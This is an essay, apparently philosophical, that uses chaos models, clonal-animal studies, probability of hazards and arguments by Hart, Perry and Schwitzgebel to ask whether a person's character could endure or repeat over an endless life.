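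### The path and the pattern

The sequence is unpredictable, but its long-run pattern is the same for almost any starting number. About 20 per cent of its values lie below 0.1, another 20 per cent above 0.9, and only 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. This is because repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly, and the squared sine is below 0.1 for angles under 18.4 degrees, about a fifth of the range from 0 to 90.

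Suppose that *x* records how combative the woman is each year. Nobody could say whether she will be combative in the year she turns 1,040, but we could safely predict that she will be very mild in about a fifth of the years of her tenth century and very combative in another fifth. Dispositions are patterns of this kind, so they could survive a great deal of unpredictability. Her attachments and projects are more like the particular sequence of yearly values. She loves her brother and is writing a history of her town because of one particular course of events, and a stable temperament would not restore that love or that project if she lost it.

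Even a lasting pattern might not be distinctively hers. Almost every starting point leads to the same pattern, so two people who began with opposite temperaments but changed by the same rule would be indistinguishable in the long run. The woman's pattern is her own only if her rule differs from other people's, though a small difference can be enough. If we multiply by 3.9 instead of 4, the sequence eventually stays above 0.095, so it is hardly ever below 0.1. A person's rule might consist of her genes, the structure of her brain or her way of making decisions. But if her rule changes over the centuries, the pattern will change with it.

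### Several attractors

An attractor is a set of states that a system settles into and stays near. Some systems have more than one. If we keep replacing *x* with (3*x* − *x*³)/2, starting at 0.01 leads to 1 and starting at −0.01 leads to −1, and both sequences get close within about 15 steps. Starting at 0.5 or 0.6 leads to 1. A small difference therefore has a lasting effect only if it puts the two starts on opposite sides of zero.

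A character could work like this if people's choices lead them into surroundings that confirm those choices. Suppose the woman at 90 is undecided about taking office, and one remark from a friend settles it. If she becomes an official, her colleagues, routine and growing expertise make her think more like an official every year. If she refuses, her friends in the protest movement have the opposite effect. After twenty years, a remark like her friend's would no longer change her mind.

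Only a rare upheaval could then move her from one attractor to another, so her character could be stable for centuries and then change completely within a few years. Someone who had known her for only a century might think her character was fixed.

### Identical animals raised alike

Biologists can study how small differences grow by raising animals with the same genes in the same surroundings. In a study that Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reproduces with notes, Freund and colleagues (2013) put 40 inbred female mice in one large, complex enclosure for three months and used 20 antennas to track tags under their skin. The researchers measured how evenly each mouse spread its time around the enclosure and added up its scores over four periods of 24 days. The variance between the mice in this running total grew 22-fold, and the researchers concluded that later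 differences had "completely wiped out" the early ones.

Part of that growth comes from adding up roaming over time. If each mouse had roamed as much in every period as it did in the first, the differences between their totals would have become four times as large, and the variance 16 times as large. The later differences must still have been at least a quarter larger than the early ones on average, but that is much less dramatic than a 22-fold increase. The better evidence for new individuality is that a mouse's early score did not reliably predict how its roaming would develop.

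Mice that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The researchers suggest that a slightly bolder mouse may explore more, and its brain may adapt to what it finds, which may lead it to explore even more. A later mouse study, *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, describes small initial differences as "augmented through self-reinforcement". The correlation between roaming and new neurons is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it.

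A standard model of self-reinforcement, Pólya's urn, starts with one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The first draw makes the urn two-thirds one colour, but the hundredth changes the proportion by less than one percentage point, so each urn settles at a proportion of its own. Every long-run proportion is equally likely, although all the urns start alike and follow the same rule.

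The mice lived together, so they may have pushed each other into different roles. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf tested this in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), using Amazon mollies, whose offspring are clones of their mother. Some fish lived alone from birth, while others spent their first 7 or 28 days with siblings. At seven weeks, the researchers measured how far each fish swam in five minutes, on four separate days. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in distance for the fish that had lived alone, and early company made no detectable difference.

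For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. The fish differed consistently in swimming speed from the first day, and the differences widened gradually. A fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in its tenth, and predictions over several weeks became more accurate as the fish grew older. Pólya's urn settles in a similar way, because the proportion of colours in it changes less with each draw. A system with sensitive dependence would have scrambled the early order of faster and slower fish.

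Some of these differences may have come from the mothers rather than from chance. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, followed 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks. The scent of a predator in the water made one group of young fish swim more slowly and hide more, but individual differences grew just as much in that group as in the other. Which mother a fish had explained about 66 per cent of the variance in swimming speed but only 2 per cent in hiding, and the mothers' own behaviour did not predict their offspring's. Studies of inbred mice suggest a smaller role for mothers, since nearly all the variation that comes from the animals' surroundings is between littermates, according to *Nonshared environment*.

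Amazon mollies can mature at about 70 days, so the longest of the studies covers only the time the fish take to grow up. The experiments are good evidence that near-identical individuals can develop lasting differences, but they can't show whether those differences would persist through a long adult life.

The urn also gives a reason for doubt, because its proportion holds steady only if every ball stays in it. Suppose each new ball instead copied the colour of one of the last hundred, as habits might if the woman forgot everything from more than a century ago. Early draws would lose their influence, and the proportion would wander until the last hundred balls were all the same colour. Every later ball would then be that colour too. With a limited memory, self-reinforcement eventually replaces the original mixture with one extreme, determined by chance.

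### Random drift and set points

Small changes can also add up without reinforcing each other. Suppose chance moves one of the woman's traits up or down by about 0.1 standard deviations a year, where a standard deviation is the typical difference between a person and the average. Many of these changes cancel out, so the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. After 100 years it is 1 standard deviation, and after 10,000 years it is 10, far outside the range of living people.

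Now suppose the trait has a set point, a level it tends to return to. Each year it moves 2 per cent of the way back to that level before chance moves it again. The pull is too weak to notice from one year to the next, but it permanently limits the drift.

| Years | Typical drift with no pull | Typical drift with a 2% yearly pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
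| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.50 |

A person with a set point can still move far from it. In this model, the woman would spend about one year in 350 more than 1.5 standard deviations from her set point, and about one year in 15,000 more than 2 away. In an endless life, her distance from it would eventually exceed any limit. But each departure would tend to reverse, and on average she would be halfway back after 34 years.

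Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, tracked 252 fruit flies in circular arenas for up to 30 days. They found that each fly's preference for turning left or right changed over periods ranging from seconds to its whole life. They also tested ten nearly inbred strains in a Y-shaped maze. In their model, a fly's preference on one day is a fraction of its preference the day before, which pulls it toward zero, plus a random step, which makes it drift. The strength of the pull and the size of the step differed between strains, so genes affect how fast a fly drifts. Drugs that raised serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, made the preferences less stable, and so did drugs that lowered it.

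In this model, every fly is pulled towards having no preference, whatever its preference was at the start. This pull keeps flies within the normal range for their species but gradually erases the differences between them. For the woman to keep her own character, she needs a fixed set point of her own, like the constant cause that Fraley and Roberts included in their model of human personality. If her set point drifted at random by only 0.01 standard deviations a year, it would typically be 1 standard deviation from where it started after 10,000 years, and the pull would keep her close to the new point instead of the original one.

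Maloney and colleagues also calculate that drift can help animals whose surroundings change within their lifetimes, because some individuals will happen to suit the new conditions. If evolution shaped how fast human traits drift, it did so for lives of several decades. Unrestrained drift that moved people 0.8 standard deviations in 70 years might do them no harm, but the same drift would move the woman more than 3 standard deviations in a thousand years.

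### Must everything possible happen?

These models leave room for large changes in a trait, and an endless life seems to give every possible change time to happen. In *The Immortal’s Dilemma*, published by Internet Infidels, George Hart argues that given infinite time, "what remains possible during that period of time is certain to occur". He concludes that someone who could not die would repeatedly want to die. Someone who could choose to die would eventually do so, and so would not be immortal. By the same reasoning, if it is always possible for the woman to become cruel, she eventually will.

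A change can be possible every year and still have a good chance of never happening, if it becomes less likely quickly enough. This counts against Hart's argument that it would be meaningless to call something an open possibility if it might never happen even in infinite time.

Let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, … be the hazards of a change in successive years, where each year's hazard is the chance that the change happens in that year if it has not happened already. The chance that it never happens is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…. When the hazards are small, each 1 − *p* is close to e^(−*p*), so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If that sum is finite and no hazard is 100 per cent, the chance that the change never happens is above zero. If the sum grows without limit, that chance is zero.

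Hart is therefore right about any constant hazard. If the woman has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing her compassion for good, she has a 37 per cent chance of still having it after 1,000 years and about a 0.005 per cent chance after 10,000. Ten separate values, each with the same hazard, would also have about a 0.005 per cent chance of all lasting 1,000 years.

A change in a person's character can be certain to happen in an unending life even if it becomes less likely each century. Suppose the chance of the change, if it hasn't happened yet, is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance that it still hasn't happened is 1 in 11 after ten centuries and 1 in 1,001 after a thousand, and it keeps falling towards zero because the sum of the hazards (the chances for each century) grows without limit. If the hazards are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and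 so on, their sum is finite, and the chance that the change never happens is exactly one half.

In *Deconstructing Deathism*, Perry (2013) answers Hart by comparing despair to a flood. A town with a 1 per cent chance of a devastating flood each year will almost certainly have one within a thousand years if the chance stays the same, but the townspeople can keep raising the levees. People who live for a very long time could likewise work on whatever makes them despair. Perry supposes that the yearly chance of a serious wish to die starts at 1 per cent and halves over some fixed period.

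| How the 1% yearly hazard changes | Sum of all hazards | Chance it ever happens | Chance it never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | No limit | 100% | 0% |
| Halves every 100 years | 1.45 | 77% | 23% |
| Halves every 50 years | 0.73 | 52% | 48% |
| Halves every 30 years | 0.44 | 35% | 65% |

Most of the risk comes early. If the risk halves every century and the woman gets through the first thousand years without such a spell, she has only about a 1 in 700 chance of ever having one.

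Perry's argument refutes Hart's general claim, but it does not show that real hazards would fall in this way. A hazard that halves every century must be below one in 10^32 a year after 10,000 years, and it is hard to believe that anyone could make a change of heart that unlikely. Perry notes that slower declines would also work. For example, the hazard could start at 1 per cent a year and fall to a quarter of that after 100 years, a ninth after 200, a sixteenth after 300, and so on. The change would then have about a 63 per cent chance of ever happening, and the hazard after 10,000 years would still be about one in a million a year.

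The hazard must keep falling, even if slowly. If one cause of the change always carried a risk of one in a million a year, it would make little difference for the first 10,000 years, but the woman would have at most a 37 per cent chance of avoiding the change for a million years and no chance of avoiding it for ever. New dangers could also appear. Perry admits that some problems might become more acute as people became more sophisticated, much as humans have more psychological problems than earthworms.

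### What could make a hazard fall

Habit might lower the hazard, since people find it easier to do what they have done many times before. Suppose the woman's habit of hearing people out grows like a colour in Pólya's urn. She starts with one ball for listening and one for refusing, and adds another listening ball each time she listens. Her chances of refusing are then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sequence whose sum has no limit, so she is certain to refuse someone eventually, even though the habit grows stronger every time. If she instead added one ball the first time, two the second, three the third and so on, she would have about a 15 per cent chance of never refusing anyone. A habit can therefore last for ever only if it strengthens fast enough. In the personality studies, people's traits became steadier into adulthood, but their steadiness then levelled off, which gives little support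 for the idea that the hazard keeps falling.

Other people can help if they notice changes that the woman overlooks. Suppose each of three friends has a 10 per cent chance of missing a change. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. But if the friends have changed along with her and share her blind spots, three of them are little more likely to notice it than one.

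A written record does not change as its reader's character changes, so the woman could write down at 40 what she cares about and why, and read it every decade. Paper eventually wears out, and people who copy it by hand make mistakes that later copyists repeat. Digital storage can avoid this by correcting errors. If a computer keeps three copies of each digit and regularly resets any copy that disagrees with the other two, an error survives only if at least two copies go wrong between checks. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong in that time, the chance of an uncorrected error is about three in a million. With five copies it is about one in a hundred million. Each successful check restores the exact original, so small errors do not add up as they do in random drift.

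In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman apply this to values. They argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values almost perfectly. Institutions run by such systems could then pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Because an AI system is digital, error correction can protect the mind that interprets the values as well as the text that states them. A human reader has no such protection, so even if the woman's record is perfect when she is 1,040, she might read "hear people out" as a rule about paperwork.

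If technicians could store her whole mind at 40, they could wake a copy every century and ask what it thought of her. That would protect the interpretation too, but she would still have to listen. At 700 she might decide that a 40-year-old's opinions were no longer worth hearing and give up the practice. Error correction does nothing to reduce this additional risk.

The number of stored copies has to keep growing if they are to last for ever. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of destruction every year, independently of the others, and technicians replace any lost copy before the next year begins. Five copies have a one in ten billion chance of all being destroyed in any given year. The risk of losing them all is only about 1 in 10,000 over a million years, but 63 per cent over ten billion. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that the chance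 of lasting for ever is above zero if the number of copies grows very slowly, with the logarithm of time. Technicians could keep one copy for the first nine years, two from year 10, three from year 100, and so on. They would need only seven copies after a million years, and the chance of never losing them all would be about 90 per cent. This depends on the copies failing independently. If a single event could destroy all of them at once, and its yearly chance never fell, they would certainly all be lost eventually.

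A person who can change her own mind faces a further difficulty. *Survival Strategies* (2008), which treats lasting for ever as a problem of probability and computation, finds that surviving through intelligence runs into trouble when the subject can modify itself. It illustrates this with the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Likewise, the woman may have no general method for checking that a series of changes to herself will never destroy what she wants to keep. But Turing's result does not prevent proofs about particular programs, so she might be able to prove that one carefully limited kind of change is safe, if she gave up all the others.

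### Losses that can be regained

Multiplying the chances of avoiding an event in each period gives the chance that it never happens. That chance matters most when the event is permanent, such as choosing to die. Hart recognises that a wish to die, by contrast, can pass, but he adds that someone who spends even 1 per cent of an infinite life in despair is in despair for an infinite time. That is true, but the other 99 per cent is infinite too. For a change that can reverse, it is more useful to ask what share of the person's life it would take up.

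Suppose the woman has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing her kindness and, once it is lost, a 1 per cent chance each year of regaining it. On average she would be kind for 1,000 years at a time and unkind for 100, so she would be kind for about 91 per cent of her life. She would lose her kindness infinitely often, but it would be odd to say that her character had not lasted. If instead the yearly chance of losing it fell fast enough for the chances to add up to a finite total, she would lose it only a finite number of times and would eventually be kind for ever.

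Whether a trait comes back depends on what caused the change. A trait with a set point reliably returns to it. A single trait that drifts with nothing pulling it back also returns to its starting point eventually, though the average wait is infinite. If three or more traits drift independently, a person will sooner or later move away from their original character and never come close to it again.

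A trait that returns must also be connected to the person's past to count as the same trait. If the woman becomes kind again because old friends remind her of how she used to treat people, or because she never lost the underlying temperament, her original kindness has survived an interruption. But she only resembles her earlier self if she becomes kind at 900 for reasons unrelated to her past. She cannot regain her love for her brother at all if no memory or record of him is left.

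Some losses also destroy the means of recovery. While she is unkind, the woman might drop the friends who remind her of her old self and delete the record she made at 40. Suppose that each unkind year carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that she does this and becomes permanently unkind. She is unkind for about 9 per cent of the time, so this would happen after about 110,000 years on average. Over a life of 10,000 years the risk is about 9 per cent. In an endless life the loss is certain, unless she makes it steadily harder to get rid of the friends and the record while she is unkind.

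## Whether a finite mind in endless time must repeat itself or outgrow itself

The threats to the woman's character described so far, such as a loss of kindness, might never happen. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has posed a dilemma that depends only on how many states her mind can be in. If her mind stays the same size, that number is limited, and in endless time she must return to some of those states. Her memories are part of each state, so she would not remember having been there before. If her mind grows without limit, she can go on having new experiences, but they will eventually be unlike anything in her present life and will keep getting stranger. Schwitzgebel wonders whether endless repetition that she cannot remember is worth wanting, and whether the being she would grow into would still be her in any sense that matters.

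### Counting states

A mind that has only ten possible states and changes once a minute must be in at least one state twice over eleven minutes, and the same reasoning works for any finite number of states. If a fixed rule determines each state from the one before, the first repeat starts a loop that never ends. If chance or outside events play a part, the mind need not loop, but it still returns to at least one state infinitely often. Whole stretches of life must repeat too, because a finite mind can have only a finite number of different centuries. Someone who lives for ever must therefore eventually live through two centuries that are the same from moment to moment.

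Schwitzgebel makes generous assumptions about the number of possible experiences. He imagines a brain with a hundred trillion neurons, about a thousand times as many as people have, and gives each neuron a hundred trillion possible states. He counts two ten-second experiences as different if even one neuron is in a different state. That allows 10^(1.4 × 10^15) experiences, a number with 1.4 quadrillion digits. Having each experience once would take a number of years only six or seven digits shorter, while the age of the universe in years has eleven digits.

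If experiences came up at random, the woman could expect an exact repeat sooner, after roughly the square root of the total number of possible experiences. That square root has about 700 trillion digits. The wait is far shorter if we ignore small differences. If she could tell apart only a million kinds of day, she would have to repeat one within about 2,740 years. Exact repetition makes no practical difference to a life of six thousand years, or even six trillion.

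A person is not a closed system, since she travels, eats and meets people. The argument still applies because it counts the states of her mind, which are finite even if the world around her keeps changing. A changing world does make a repeat less complete, though. If she makes a friend exactly as she did long ago, feeling exactly what she felt then, the friend may still be a new person who benefits from the friendship, so her life has not repeated even though her experience has.

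### What need not happen

Even if something must repeat, it doesn't follow that everything possible must happen. Hart wrongly drew that inference about despair, which may never come if its hazard falls fast enough. The decimal 0.1010010001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, shows the same point without probabilities. After the point it uses only the digits 0 and 1, each infinitely often, but it never settles into a repeating cycle and never contains a 9.

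An early pattern can also disappear for good. The sequence 101 begins this decimal and never appears again, because every later pair of 1s has at least two zeros between them. In the same way, the woman's character at 40 could disappear and never return.

An endless life need not take a person through the mind of every saint and tyrant, though Schwitzgebel points out that ruling out some states only brings the repetition, or the strangeness, sooner. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues for a stronger conclusion about the universe in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*. He suggests that particles may keep moving forever, so that every arrangement of matter with more than a zero chance will occur infinitely often, including near-duplicates of everyone now alive. But this conclusion requires that the chances not dwindle over time, and a person's chances of becoming a tyrant might dwindle.

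A mind that loops may never return to where it began. Suppose a fixed rule takes state 1 to state 2, then to 3, then to 4, and then back to 2. The mind cycles through the last three states forever and never sees state 1 again. This can happen whenever two states lead to the same next state. Forgetting has that effect, since two women who differ only in one memory become exactly alike once it fades. Only a rule that never merges states in this way guarantees a return to the starting point, whatever that point is. So the woman's life can be certain to repeat even though the character she had at 40 may never come back.

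### The goldfish pool

A repeating life may be better than it sounds. Schwitzgebel imagines a goldfish that remembers only the last thirty seconds, as goldfish are popularly but wrongly believed to do. It swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, and the same reeds, stones and fish seem new to it each time. If someone explained this to the goldfish, it would still want to see what was round the next bend, and Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right. He concludes that good experiences are worth having again even if they are exact repeats, though the first time may be special.

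Hart disagrees. In his essay for Internet Infidels, he says that a life repeated over and over is a single life, just as someone who reads one book twice has not read two books. *duplicating universe* (2015) contrasts a summative view, on which repeating a good thing doubles the goodness, with an indifference view, on which a true repetition that nobody remembers adds nothing. The indifference view fits Hart's case better than the goldfish's. Hart is judging the whole life from outside, where the repeats add no new content, while the goldfish is deciding whether to have its next experience, as the woman would be.

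The goldfish's surroundings repeat, but its character lasts because it stays friendly throughout. The woman could live like this if she forgot events, as in Greene's model of fading memory, but kept her temperament, her values and a few central memories. Her character would then last in the plainest sense, and only her experiences would repeat.

If a person's character disappears and later returns, it counts as the same character only if its return depends on that person's past. For comparison, if a dealer repeatedly splits a 52-card pack exactly in half and interleaves the halves one card at a time, keeping the top card on top, the original order returns after eight shuffles. After four shuffles the pack looks thoroughly mixed, but it still contains all the information needed to restore the original order. A dealer who shuffles at random will also get the original order back, after about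 8 × 10^67 shuffles on average, but by then the match is due to chance and doesn't depend on the original order.

We can apply the same test to the woman by asking whether the later character would have been different if the original had been. If she had been gentler at 40, then with perfect shuffles the woman who returned would be gentler too, so her character would have survived in a scrambled form. With random shuffles, her gentleness at 40 would make no difference, and the later character would only resemble the first. Human forgetting is much closer to random shuffling, because the traces of a lost memory spread into the rest of the world, and only the return of the whole world to its earlier state would reliably bring them back together.

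If chain continuity is enough for survival, the woman could be the same person throughout even if her later character merely resembled her first one, just as a randomly shuffled pack is still the same pack. If she had died and chance had assembled a molecule-for-molecule copy of her long afterwards, no chain would connect her to the copy. Schwitzgebel thinks such a copy would probably not be her, for the same reason that a duplicate on a distant planet would not be.

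### How much a mind must grow

A mind can avoid exact repetition by growing very slowly. It needs about log₂ *t* binary digits of storage to tell *t* moments apart, so one extra digit each time its age doubles is enough. After 10^100 moments it would need only 333 digits. A person could live the same pleasant century forever, with the same friends and the same music, as long as her calendar never reused a date. Her character would stay the same, but she would never be in exactly the same state twice.

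This shows that the dilemma is not logically airtight, but few people would find that life much better than a loop. Schwitzgebel could reply that a new date is not a relevant difference. The life he has in mind keeps providing new things that matter to the person living it, which requires much more growth. *Complex Novelty* argues that the range of problems a mind can enjoy grows more than proportionally with brain size. A chimpanzee, for example, cannot understand a Rubik's Cube. But if it grew a mind that enjoyed the cube's mathematics, its new pleasures would have little to do with its old ones, so the example also supports Schwitzgebel.

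Unlimited mental growth may be physically impossible. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom *Scientific Eschatology* quotes, thought it "highly unsatisfactory" to be immortal with a finite memory, because one would have to erase all trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. He proposed storing memories in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which people could measure ever more precisely as the universe expanded. By his estimate, the capacity would grow with the logarithm of time, roughly the minimum rate needed to avoid exact repetition. *Scientific Eschatology* adds that storage can expand for ever only in a system whose entropy, a measure of how many arrangements its parts can take, has no upper limit.

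Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that conscious life cannot be eternal if consciousness has a physical, computational basis. They reason that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy and information, and that finite information allows only a finite number of distinct computations. They add that a mind with finite memory must erase things, which uses up energy. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that the core of his argument survives if analogue computers replace digital ones. If Krauss and Starkman are right, the woman's life will end before she can face Schwitzgebel's dilemma.

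### The shrinking first century

Hart argues that a person who could grow without limit and forgot nothing would still lose herself. If she stored equal amounts from every century, her first century would make up 10 per cent of her memory at age 1,000, 1 per cent at 10,000, and one part in ten million at a billion. Perry calls this the problem of dilution. Hart thinks that a mind that expanded to hold everything would become "more like a line of descendants" than a single individual.

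Perry replies that a librarian does not value the old books less because new ones arrive. If the librarian is also a historian, an old volume may influence her work even if she seldom opens it. He adds that an immortal could decide how often to recall each part of the past. The simplest schedule would give half of all recall time to the first century, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. Each century would keep its share forever, but the fortieth would receive only about a trillionth of the time. An immortal who did nothing but remember would spend about a three-hundredth of a second on it every hundred years.

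His better schedule gives century *n* the share

c(1/(*n* + c − 1) − 1/(*n* + c)),

where c is any positive number. When we add up the shares, the part subtracted for each century cancels the part added for the next. The total therefore approaches 100 per cent without ever exceeding it, however long she lives. With c = 10, the first century gets 10 × (1/10 − 1/11), or 1/11, which is about 9 per cent.

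| Century | Halving schedule | Perry's schedule, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2nd | 25% | 7.6% |
| 10th | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 40th | about a trillionth | 0.4% |
| 1,000th | practically nothing | 0.001% |

Each century's share of the time spent on recall never changes, and the first ten centuries together always get half. Perry supposes that an immortal might spend a tenth of her life on recall. She would then spend about 11 months of every century recalling her first hundred years, and about 15 days recalling her fortieth century.

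The schedule solves the problem of dilution as Hart states it, since the first century keeps its share of her attention even as its share of her memory shrinks. But it brings back some of the repetition that growth was meant to avoid. At 11 months a century, she would spend a hundred years on her first century every 11,000 years, so by the age of a million she would have gone over it about 90 times. She might keep finding new things in it, as people do in a great novel, or she might come to know it so well that it no longer moved her.

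### Remembering a character and having one

Perry's schedule preserves access to the past, but it is doubtful that this is enough to preserve a character. Perry quotes the theologian John Hick, who reread the diary he had kept at fifteen. Hick knew the diary was his and could remember some of the events in it. He followed the boy's career "with interest and sympathy" but did not feel that the boy was himself. Perry thinks that wiser and kinder immortals would find it easier to feel kinship with their earlier selves. But people can feel kinship with someone without being like them, just as a biographer may understand Napoleon's ambition thoroughly without being ambitious herself.

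A person's character has to show in what she does, so remembering an old disposition can help preserve it but cannot replace it. Suppose a million-year-old woman recalls every week how angry officials made her at 40. Something of her character at 40 remains if the memory still leads her to hear people out. If she enjoys it as a historical curiosity and goes back to ignoring complaints, she has kept only a record of that character.

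Hart's argument is also weaker because dispositions don't depend on recall. Perry describes an "ambience", a general feeling of being a particular individual that comes from past experiences without referring to any of them. He doubts that this would be enough without memories of events, but it suggests that a person's share of stored information is a poor measure of what is left of her. A few lasting values could guide a mind of any size, just as a few pages of rules govern every game of chess. Hart's shrinking share is therefore a serious problem for memories but less so for values.

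Growth could still change what her values mean in practice. At 40, she hears people out by sitting across a desk from one person at a time. If her mind grew until it could follow a billion lives at once, she might have a disposition with the same name and nothing else in common with the old one. It would be hard to say whether she had kept her principle or merely the words for it. This is a better version of Hart's worry about a line of descendants, because it concerns what she is like and doesn't depend on how much she can store.

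### Everyone and no one

Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Immortal" combines repetition and change. A Roman soldier drinks from a river that makes people immortal, and finds that one of the silent cave-dwellers living beside it is Homer, who has almost forgotten the *Odyssey*. The soldier wanders the world for centuries, then drinks from another river that makes him mortal again. When he rereads his account of his life, he finds Homer's words and interests mixed with his own. He writes, "I have been Homer; soon, like Ulysses, I shall be Nobody," and adds that soon he will be all men.

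Borges's immortals make the same mistake as Hart when they believe that in infinite time all things happen to everyone. They conclude that being everyone is much the same as being no one, since if every immortal eventually had every character, no character would distinguish one of them from another. Williams made a related point when he argued that having a character means being open to some experiences and closed to others. The woman need not lose her character this way, because endless time need not turn her into everyone. But Borges's soldier loses himself after only about 1,600 years, by forgetting which memories are his, and that could happen in a finite life.

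Richard (2023), in *Persistence at Eternity*, uses the story to test theories of personal identity. He argues that any chain of mental states must be finite, and perhaps any chain of bodily states too, so a true immortal would eventually outlast them all. This does not follow, because even if every memory fades in a finite time, the chain has no last link as long as new memories always overlap with old ones, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one. The soldier's story is a better test of whether a character can last than of whether a person can.

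### What each theory can accept

Animalists can easily accept a repeating life, since an animal remains the same animal however often it has the same thoughts. Limitless growth would be harder for them to accept, because a human brain has a limited capacity and Olson denies that an organism could become a machine. The woman's extra memories might therefore have to be kept outside her, like books. On the brain view, she could survive the gradual growth of her brain, although it would eventually be nothing like a human one. A soul might repeat itself or grow without limit. Swinburne's argument shows at most that a soul could have any character, which leaves open how much it could hold.

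Chain continuity can hold whether a life repeats or grows. Lewis's theory is stricter, because he also requires direct connections. If a woman in the repeating life returned by chance to her exact state at 40, Lewis would still count her as a different person, because the links must be causal. In the growing life, a woman who never forgets keeps the same number of direct links to her first century for ever, but they become a tiny part of her mind. One person could therefore last through the whole life if we count the links, but not if we measure their share of her mind.

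Theories of character divide differently. Williams required the later life to satisfy the aims a person has now, so a repeating life in which she keeps her values and forgets her experiences would come closest to meeting this condition. Others, including More, think a character can last by changing in the right way, and they would prefer growth. A repeating life would not count as development for them, because she would keep losing what she had learned. They would accept a growing life if each change came from her own reasons, however far the changes took her.

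### Life outside time

A tradition in Christian theology, often associated with Augustine, offers a way to avoid the dilemma. It holds that eternal life lies outside time, as numbers do, rather than continuing without end. Such a life would have no later moments in which to repeat or outgrow anything.

Hart objects in the Internet Infidels essay that thinking, feeling and acting all take time, so a timeless existence would be static and hard to tell apart from death. Perry also rejects the idea. A defender could reply that eternity is too different from ordinary life for human ways of thinking to apply, but then it is unclear what anyone who hopes for it is hoping for.

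Timelessness would preserve the woman's character in one respect, because nothing outside time can change. But her character consists largely of what she tends to do, and outside time she could not lose her temper with an official, forgive him or finish a piece of music. She might still have her character in the way that a completed life has one, as a settled fact about how she lived, but she would have that even if she had died at 80.
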